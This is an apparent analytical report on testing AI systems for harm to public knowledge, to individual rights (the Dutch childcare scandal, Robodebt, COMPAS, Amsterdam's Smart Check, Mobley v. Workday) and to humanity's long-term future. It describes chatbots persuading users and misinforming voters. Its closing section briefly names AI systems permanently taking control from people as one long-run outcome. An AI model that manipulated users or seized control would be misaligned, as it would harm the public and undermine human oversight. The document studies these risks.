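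A rise of three points might mean that everyone felt slightly warmer towards a candidate but voted exactly as before, so it does not show that three voters in a hundred changed sides. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it is unclear how often anyone would choose such a conversation outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. The main result in both projects is a change in opinion, which does not show whether anyone came away believing the false claims.

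Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The two teams largely agree about tailoring, but on conversation the result from Hackenburg and colleagues probably deserves more weight because their experiment was much larger.

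### Selecting what people see

A feed can leave people less informed even if everything in it is true, for example by replacing news with entertainment. To show this, a researcher would change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave everyone else's alone, and later test what both groups know. Most experiments so far have focused on attitudes.

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one that replaced people's usual feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarization. The newest-first feeds contained more untrustworthy content, so the usual algorithms did better on this measure.

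Another of the Meta experiments came closer to testing knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The eight outcomes included belief in false claims, and none of them changed measurably. Social media can also add to what people know. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a later field experiment that found both effects.

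Two experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed, for example, hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension pushed these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

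The team compares each change to about three years of the long-run trend in American polarization, but the estimates are imprecise. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the plausible range runs from 0.15 to about 4 degrees. Warmth towards opponents also differs from knowledge, since a voter may detest the other party and still know its programme in detail.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users in 2023 to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The effects appeared among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable,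 and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on people who had started on it.

Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry by the accounts that people follow. The algorithm shows users more posts from conservative activists, and some users start following them. Those users still see the activists' posts if they later switch the algorithm off. This could explain Meta's null results too. By 2020, people had used Facebook's algorithmic feed for years, and removing the algorithm did not undo whatever it had already done. An experiment that switches an algorithm off tests whether its effects are reversible, so a null result doesn't show that it never had any.

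This explanation is good but may be incomplete. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform during one summer. It found no effect on hostility between the parties, whichever way people switched feeds. That fits the Meta results better than those of Piccardi and colleagues, although their extension targeted hostile posts directly and was therefore a much stronger treatment.

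Someone who judges the investigations into Trump unacceptable may know all the relevant facts, so a shift in that opinion does not necessarily show harm to public knowledge. The change in content is more worrying. News organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. Cutting the share of news by more than half could easily leave people less informed, but the experiment measured opinions and did not test whether people knew less.

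### The slow loss of sources and expertise

A system can also damage public knowledge even when every user gets good answers. If people stop reading newspapers, posting solutions or learning skills because a machine does these things for them, both people and machines may eventually have less to learn from.

This is the hardest of the four to test. It takes years of data showing that independent sources or skilled people are disappearing, that AI is the cause, and that the public knows less as a result. Randomised experiments help little because the control group reads the same thinned-out newspapers as everyone else, so small effects in feed experiments cannot rule out damage to shared sources of knowledge.

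There are some worrying signs so far. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) reports that public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25%. According to the EBU, the Financial Times has said that 25% to 30% fewer readers now arrive through search. An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, found that AI had written at least part of about 9% of new articles, mostly at smaller local outlets, and that the newspapers usually did not tell readers. The clinicians who got worse at spotting tumours unaided may also have lost expertise.

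None of these shows that the public knows less. If the missing Stack Overflow posts were mostly repeats of questions already answered, little was lost. A newspaper can lose visitors and still pay its reporters, and a local paper might use AI to cover council meetings it would otherwise ignore.

Researchers therefore rely partly on formal models. In 2026, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar published a model in which AI causes what they call knowledge collapse. Kallel sets out the model's main parts. A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how the model works.

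1. The members of a profession share a stock of general knowledge worth 100 points. A tenth of it goes out of date each year.
2. Each member also has problems of her own to solve. If she works one out herself, she combines the general knowledge with the details of her case and gets the full 100 points of value. The effort costs her something between 0 and 50 points, and members are spread evenly across that range.
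3. Working things out has a useful side effect, because members post their solutions and correct each other's mistakes. If everybody does this, they add 10 points a year to the stock, which exactly replaces what goes out of date.
4. An AI system arrives that provides 60% of the full value for no effort. Working a problem out now gains a member only 40 points more than asking the AI, so the fifth of members whose effort costs more than 40 points stop doing it.
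5. The others add only 8 points, and the stock falls to 98. Since a smaller stock makes working things out less rewarding, a few more members stop the next year, and the stock falls again.

In this example, the stock shrinks by 2% every year:

| Year | Shared stock | Members who still work problems out | Value of asking the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 60 |
| 10 | 82 | 65% | 49 |
| 20 | 67 | 53% | 40 |
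| 35 | 49 | 39% | 30 |

Everyone in the example behaves sensibly. One member loses 45 points to the effort of solving a problem. Before the AI arrived, she gained 55 points from solving one. Asking the AI gives her 60, so she switches. By year 5 the AI's answers are worth only 54 points to her, less than she gained before the AI arrived. But solving problems herself would now give her only 45, so she keeps asking.

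A more accurate AI can make things worse. If it provided only 40% of the full value, everyone would keep working problems out and the stock of knowledge would hold steady. At 80%, the stock would shrink by 6% a year. In the original model, too, welfare does not always rise as AI becomes more accurate, but knowledge settles at a low level instead of falling towards zero.

The result depends on assumptions that might be false. One is that people readily give up effort when a substitute appears. If nobody had lost more than 40 points by making the effort, nobody would have stopped. Another is that the AI adds nothing to the shared stock, which would be false for a system that discovers and publishes new things. The decline would also never start if better archives captured a quarter more from each person who still does the work, because the remaining 80% would then add 10 points a year. Kallel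 favours a similar remedy, better collection of knowledge that people have checked, and stresses that collapse is not guaranteed.

Another model, in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), tracks human skill, the skill of AI models, the size and quality of a shared archive, and demand for AI's answers. It adds the possibility that AI models learn from an archive they have helped to fill. If their contributions lower its quality, the next AI models may be worse. People's skills may decline too, and their contributions would then decline as well. Depending on the model's settings, the archive can grow, stagnate, rebound, oscillate or collapse. With so many possible outcomes, the model can't be used to forecast what will happen, but a regulator can use it to decide what to start measuring now.

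### How large are the effects?

Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because false content was already plentiful and demand limits its spread. Making more of it, or making it look better, should therefore change little. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who look for it.

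The sceptics are probably right that large numbers of fake articles would barely change most people's beliefs. Much of the experimental evidence fits this view. Personalising arguments made them barely more persuasive in the largest persuasion study, and changing what Facebook users saw did not measurably change what they believed.

Budak and colleagues' argument applies less well to chatbots that make ordinary mistakes. The voters in file A asked a reasonable question, without looking for false information, and some of them got a wrong answer. Their exposure depended on using the chatbot, not on a taste for conspiracy theories. Nor is it entirely reassuring when exposure is concentrated among a few people. If a false cancer cure reaches one person in a thousand, the average effect on public knowledge is tiny, but some of those people may refuse treatment. Budak and colleagues accept this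 and recommend holding platforms accountable for what the most exposed people see.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that small average effects can still matter in close decisions. Vargiu and Nai are right to make this point about elections, but whether an effect changes the outcome depends on how many votes it moves. In a hypothetical constituency with 50,000 voters, 7%, or 3,500 people, get news from a chatbot. If it persuades one in a hundred of them to switch from one main candidate to the other, 35 votes move and the gap between the candidates changes by 70, which would change the winner in few races. If it persuades one in ten, the gap changes by 700, which would change the winner in more of them. These figures assume that the votes all move in the same direction. Errors that mislead some voters towards each party mostly cancel out in the result, even though just as many people have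 been misled.

A second reply is that small effects add up over repeated conversations with a chatbot. They do, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation moves her by three points, and a third of the effect remains after each month. She will be three points from her starting position after the first conversation, four after the second, about 4.3 after the third, and never more than 4.5. Repetition would do much more than this only if the effects faded more slowly with repetition, or if the chatbot changed whom she listens to for the rest of the month. The people who kept following activists on X are some evidence that the second can happen.

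Repeated decisions based on a system's answers are a stronger reason for concern than repeated persuasion. Elections happen every few years, but people ask about medicines, contracts and benefits every day. Wrong answers to these questions can do damage even if they lean in different directions, because one person's mistake about her medicine doesn't cancel out another's. Some people argue that public knowledge should take priority over individual rights and humanity's long-term future because solving any problem depends on it. These everyday decisions probably support that argument better than elections do.

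### From exposure to a changed decision

People who overestimate harm to public knowledge often assume that everyone who saw a claim believed it, or that everyone who believed it acted on it.

File A shows how much this can matter. Two million people use the chatbot. Suppose one in ten asks about postal votes, which is 200,000 people. If the chatbot gets the deadline wrong 5% of the time, 10,000 of them see a wrong date. Perhaps half of these check the date elsewhere or see the right one on the ballot paper, leaving 5,000 who believe the chatbot. If a fifth of those post their ballots too late as a result, 1,000 people lose their votes. A newspaper might report that the chatbot has exposed two million voters to false information. That figure is 2,000 times the number who lose their votes, but 1,000 lost votes is still a serious harm that the regulator should investigate.

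The regulator can measure each of these steps separately. It can use the company's logs to count how many people asked, an audit to find how often the answer was wrong, a survey to find out who believed it, and the election office's figures to see how many ballots arrived late. If a figure is missing, the regulator should give a range and say that it is a guess. It should not assume that the unmeasured steps make the harm smaller, because a voter who never used the chatbot may have heard the wrong date from a neighbour who did.

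The same care is needed when generalising from one platform to the whole public. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, but in a survey of 48 countries only about 7% of people said they got news from AI assistants each week. Applying the 45% from the EBU's audit to all 800 million users would therefore include people who use ChatGPT for other tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet. Results from X are also hard to generalise, because Gauthier and colleagues recruited people who used it at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among those who use it less. X's users also watch television and talk to their families, so a feed with less news may leave some of them unaware of a story and make no difference to others.

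Null results may not generalise either. The Meta experiments covered two platforms during one election and changed the feeds of people who had used those platforms for years. They are good evidence that adjusting Facebook's feed in 2020 would not have changed many minds within a few months. They are much weaker evidence about how a feed affects a teenager who opens her first account today, or about the effects of a chatbot that gives her a single answer instead of dozens of posts.

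## Testing whether a system violates people's rights

A small average effect can be reassuring about public knowledge, but much less so about rights. If a welfare agency treats 99 claimants properly and cuts off the hundredth without a hearing, she still has a complaint. A rights test compares what happened to a person with what she was entitled to. Her entitlement is usually easier to establish than what would have happened without the system, which a test of public knowledge has to estimate. The main difficulty in testing for rights violations is finding the people whose rights may have been violated, since many of them never learn that software was involved.

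### Five steps

To test file B, the benefit-fraud score, the regulator can go through these steps:

1. Name the right and its legal source. "The score is unfair" is too vague to test. The claimants' right to equal treatment might come from the European Convention on Human Rights or a national equality law, and their right to a hearing from administrative law. The source determines what counts as a violation and who has to prove it.
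2. Find everyone the system affected. This includes claimants who never complained, and also those with low scores, because the next step needs somebody to compare with.
3. Compare groups. What share of immigrants did the agency flag, stop paying and wrongly accuse, and what share of other claimants?
4. Trace the decision from the data to the consequence. Which facts raised the score, what did the official see, could she overrule it, and what did the law make her do next?
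5. Check for notice and appeal. Did claimants know about the score, receive reasons, and get a real chance to answer before the money stopped?

A system can pass the third step but fail the fifth. For example, if the agency wrongly cuts off immigrants at the same rate as everyone else, it may be treating them equally while denying everyone it cuts off a hearing.

The third step also rarely settles a case alone. Direct discrimination treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call "disparate impact", applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group without good reason. An eyesight test for lorry drivers excludes more older applicants than younger ones, but it is probably lawful because drivers need to see. A gap between groups therefore needs a justification, and the agency may have one.

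### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a parent can end up owing money without having done anything wrong. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a program called the risk classification model to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

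The model's developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. From these they derived several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points that counted towards an applicant's risk score. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model could also adjust itself based on new cases. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who did not learn why the score was high, and suspended payments to those parents.

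One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, since the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. This defence is weak because a foreign parent could still get a higher risk score than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical. The authority used citizenship to decide whom to suspect. A state can legitimately consider nationality when deciding who qualifies for a benefit, but foreign parents who lived legally in the country and worked or studied there qualified for this one too.

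Most of the financial damage came from the steps that followed. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often refused to tell them what was missing. If a signature was missing, or parents were late paying their own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid. Suppose two families, one in the lowest income group and one in the highest, each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and each forget a signature. The poorer family, whose benefit covered 96% of the cost, has to repay €14,400, while the richer family has to repay €5,000. Officials also assumed, without checking, that anyone they had labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents were not allowed to repay in instalments, and some lost their homes.

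In July 2020 the data protection authority, which conducted one of three official investigations, called the tax authority's processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The tax authority should have deleted this information in 2014 but still held it on more than 1.4 million people in 2018. The investigation also found that tax officials used nationality to search for suspects. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the data on second nationalities.

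*Unprecedented injustice*, published in December 2020 by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, found that the tax authority, the legislators who wrote the rigid rules and the administrative courts that upheld them had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. The committee's remit did not cover the use of nationality in risk profiles, so the report is not proof of algorithmic discrimination, although people sometimes cite it that way.

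The best group comparison came from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which began its own investigation after several dozen parents complained. An account on the blog of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, explains the method. The Institute obtained data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. For each procedure, it counted how many parents of foreign and of Dutch descent had the bad outcome and how many did not. It then calculated an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups:

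| Procedure | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule for high benefits and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by CAF, an anti-fraud team | 16.10 | Programme had ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on a fraud blacklist (rougher estimate) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

Dutch News' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022) reported the first figure, an odds ratio of 8.39, as meaning that these parents were eight times more likely to be selected. That is right only if selection is rare, because odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. If the model selected 1% of parents of Dutch descent, the ratio means it selected 7.8% of other parents, nearly eight times the rate. If it selected 20% of parents of Dutch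 descent, the same ratio means it selected 68% of the others, a little over three times the rate.

The Institute found a presumption of indirect discrimination, so in each complaint the tax authority would have to prove that it had treated the parent equally. This finding is weaker than a finding that every flagged parent suffered discrimination. The comparison did not adjust for income or family size, which may explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the model used citizenship directly.

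A regulator who examined only the risk score would have missed the largest gap, which was in CAF's investigations of whole groups of parents at once. Amnesty likewise calls the model it studied a small but important part of the scandal. If the authority had picked parents at random, the repayment rules would still have ruined honest families, although they would not have harmed immigrants so disproportionately.

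Nobody knows exactly how many people were affected. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of parents wrongly accused at nearly 35,000. More than 69,000 people had applied for compensation by the end of 2025, and officials had assessed all of their applications, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Officials found that some applicants were not victims. The rest received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average, and some are still waiting for payment for further losses. The government has set aside €11.6 billion for the recovery operation and hopes to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. Amnesty objected in 2021 that a fixed sum did not address the discrimination itself.

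### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple formula to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning or secret profile. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight. If this was more than she had reported while on benefits, and she could not show otherwise, the government billed her.

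By law, however, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports an income of zero for 13 fortnights. The formula spreads her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. To clear herself, she may have to find payslips from years ago.

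Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method did not fit the law. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Under the settlement, the government returned the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

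The first of the five steps would have been enough to stop Robodebt, because anyone who compared the formula with the statute could see that they measured different things. A group comparison might have missed the problem, because if the formula had overcharged men and women equally often, it would have passed a test for sex discrimination despite producing hundreds of thousands of unlawful bills.

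### Why fairness measures conflict

When the regulator compares groups, it has to choose a measure, and reasonable measures can give opposite answers. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

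Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that no score can generally satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

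An invented fraud score shows why:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases of fraud | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| True cases the score flags | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Innocent people it flags | 160 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people it flags | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

The score catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and half of its flags are wrong in each. Yet an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The first group has twice as many correct flags, so it also has twice as many wrong ones, and those are spread across fewer innocent people.

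The general formula is:

share of innocent people flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the true rate of fraud in the group, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of true cases the score catches. For the first group this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the second 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.9%. If v and c are the same for both groups but p is not, the results must differ unless the score never flags an innocent person or catches no true cases.

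The regulator could require 8.9% for both groups. The score would then flag only 71 innocent people in the first group. If it still caught all 160 true cases, 69% of its flags there would be correct, compared with 50% in the second group. An official would have good reason to treat a flag as stronger evidence against someone in the first group than against someone in the second. In practice, it would be hard to stop flagging 89 innocent people without missing some of the true cases.

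The most important measure depends on what a flag does to people. In file B, a flag stops their income, and the right at stake belongs mainly to claimants who did nothing wrong, so the best measure is probably the share of innocent claimants who are flagged. If a flag brought extra help instead, the regulator should worry more about the people the score missed.

The proof also assumes the true rates are known, and they often aren't. COMPAS's critics and defenders counted new charges, not new crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between the groups' recorded rates comes from policing. The regulator has the same problem with file B, where the agency finds more fraud among immigrants partly because it investigates more of them.

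### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Other Dutch systems have failed. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes a national system for detecting misuse of student grants that was more likely to flag students from racialised groups and those in vocational education. Rotterdam stopped using a welfare-fraud model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and officials believed it could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights.

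The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find mistakes in a larger share of the applications it did investigate, and avoid bias. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. If an applicant scored above a threshold, an investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the person's home.

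For its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on this and three other measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
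| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that investigators believed roughly 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones deserved a closer look. The two groups' rates also differed in the invented example, but here they depended on investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

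The city then adjusted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications without problems. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city ended the experiment that November. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

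Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because there were so few applications.

Full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely to be flagged than other people, and correcting another bias widened that gap. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants in general while treating migrant women unfairly. No audit can check every such combination of characteristics, because the number of combinations grows too quickly as characteristics are added.

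After ending the experiment, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, who according to its own tests also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The comparison is worth making, and Amsterdam deserves credit for measuring the human process. But it doesn't address the objection of the city's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits. The Council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Even a model that spread its mistakes evenly would send investigators to the homes of honest people, and testing whether the mistakes are equal doesn't settle whether those visits are justified.

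### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and never got one. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort applications. Its Candidate Skills Match feature rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job, from "strong" to "low".

Mobley's record of rejections is striking but cannot prove discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, a person who applied for 100 jobs would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected for all of them. Among a million such applicants,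 nearly 400 would be rejected every time, and applicants with weaker qualifications would be rejected far more often.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity for a protected group, identify the practice they are challenging, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

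That order, from May 2025, let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. He had to meet only a low bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The judge decided that he had plausibly described a common policy. She did not decide whether the software discriminates, though some people read the order as a ruling against Workday. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

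In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to split up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same pattern of rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

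The last argument relies on people who joined a lawsuit about rejections, and they will mostly report rejections whichever features an employer used. It would be powerful if it compared the rejection rates of all applicants. The missing ages are a problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show a disparity, but missing data doesn't show that the software treated older people fairly. Applicants are hardly at fault for not knowing whether a program scored them, because usually only the employer and Workday could tell them. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

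### What audits and court records miss

A good audit proves what a system did to the people in the data, but auditors mostly see systems whose owners let them look. When Lighthouse Reports (2023) contacted dozens of cities about their welfare algorithms, only Rotterdam would share its code. In Amsterdam, privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back the totals. Published audits may therefore make the average system look better than it is, because an agency with something to hide is less likely to cooperate.

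Auditors can sometimes test a system without seeing its code. Computer Weekly describes an investigation of a Swedish benefit-fraud system that used only aggregate data on the outcomes of fraud investigations. The analysis found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. This method can reveal a disparity, but it can't show which factor in the model produced it.

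Testing for discrimination also requires data on who belongs to which group. The Dutch Institute had to work inside the tax authority's computer system and waited about five months for the first data. If an organisation holds no data on age or ethnicity, neither it nor anyone else can easily test for discrimination.

Court records are good evidence of the facts a court has decided, but many cases end before a court decides the facts. A company may settle without admitting anything, and a judge may dismiss a strong complaint because it was filed too late. The number of judgments against a type of system is therefore a poor guide to how often it violates rights. In the early Robodebt cases, for example, some people won at a tribunal, but the government did not appeal those decisions to the Federal Court, and the scheme continued.

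Neither kind of record includes violations that nobody noticed. The regulator can estimate these by sampling. Suppose the agency in file B has flagged 8,000 claimants and 40 have complained. The regulator picks 200 of the 8,000 at random, re-examines their cases and finds that the agency wrongly stopped payments to 30 of them, or 15%. Allowing for chance, the agency probably did the same to between 10% and 20% of everyone it flagged, or 800 to 1,600 people. Counting complaints would have missed at least 95% of them. The sample still leaves out people who were entitled to benefits but didn't apply because they feared an investigation.

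Regulators who wait for complaints can miss violations even when a law requires companies to disclose what they do. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring programs, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breaking the rules. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

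### Harms spread thinly over many people

Some critics object that individual rights are the wrong way to address harms that algorithmic systems spread over millions of people. Suppose a hiring program lowers an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 7%. Over a million applications, older people would receive 10,000 fewer offers. But 92 of every 93 rejected applicants would have been rejected anyway, so no individual could show that she lost a job because of the program.

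One reply is that the right in question is to compete on equal terms, and the program violates it for everyone whose chances it lowers. Judge Lin took this view in her 2025 order, writing that the applicants are alike, whatever their qualifications, because they were "allegedly required to compete on unequal footing". When Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered that this was no reason to leave them uninformed.

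Another reply is collective redress, which lets many people bring their claims together or lets an organisation bring them on everyone's behalf. If a company unlawfully sells data about five million people and owes each of them €20, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer, but together they are owed €100 million. The Robodebt class action recovered money for people who would never have sued alone. An equality body can also start an investigation itself, as the Dutch Institute did. Some legal systems also recognise collective rights, which belong to a group rather than to its individual members, such as a trade union's right to bargain or an indigenous people's right to its land.

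These replies answer much of the objection, but they work better for small losses than for losses people don't know about. More than 15,000 people joined the age claim against Workday because the case was public and they could suspect that the software had affected them. Someone who has never heard of a risk score can't join a case about it unless a court or regulator makes the company find her.

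Collective redress also needs a legal claim. The voters in file A who changed their minds after reading a false summary of a party's programme may not have one, either individually or as a group. If the regulator wants to act for them, it will have to rely on evidence of harm to public knowledge.

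## Estimating the risk to humanity's long-term future

The regulator can check a chatbot's answers for file A and reopen a sample of benefit decisions for file B. For file C, the unreleased model, the regulator has no past catastrophes to examine, so it has to rely on arguments about how one might happen, on forecasts, and on tests of what models can do now.

Forecasts of this risk vary enormously. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero. Much of the variation comes from real disagreement about AI, but people also give different numbers because they are estimating different outcomes.

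### Four outcomes

Someone who talks about a long-run risk from AI may mean any of these:

- Extinction. Everyone dies, for example in a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help.
- Permanent loss of human control. People may survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make the important decisions and people can't take that power back.
- Lasting tyranny. A few people use AI to rule everyone else, and nobody can remove them.
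- Slow change in people themselves. After generations of relying on AI, people become less able to think or govern without it, and perhaps even their genes change.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count the first three as existential risks. They use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow it to recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

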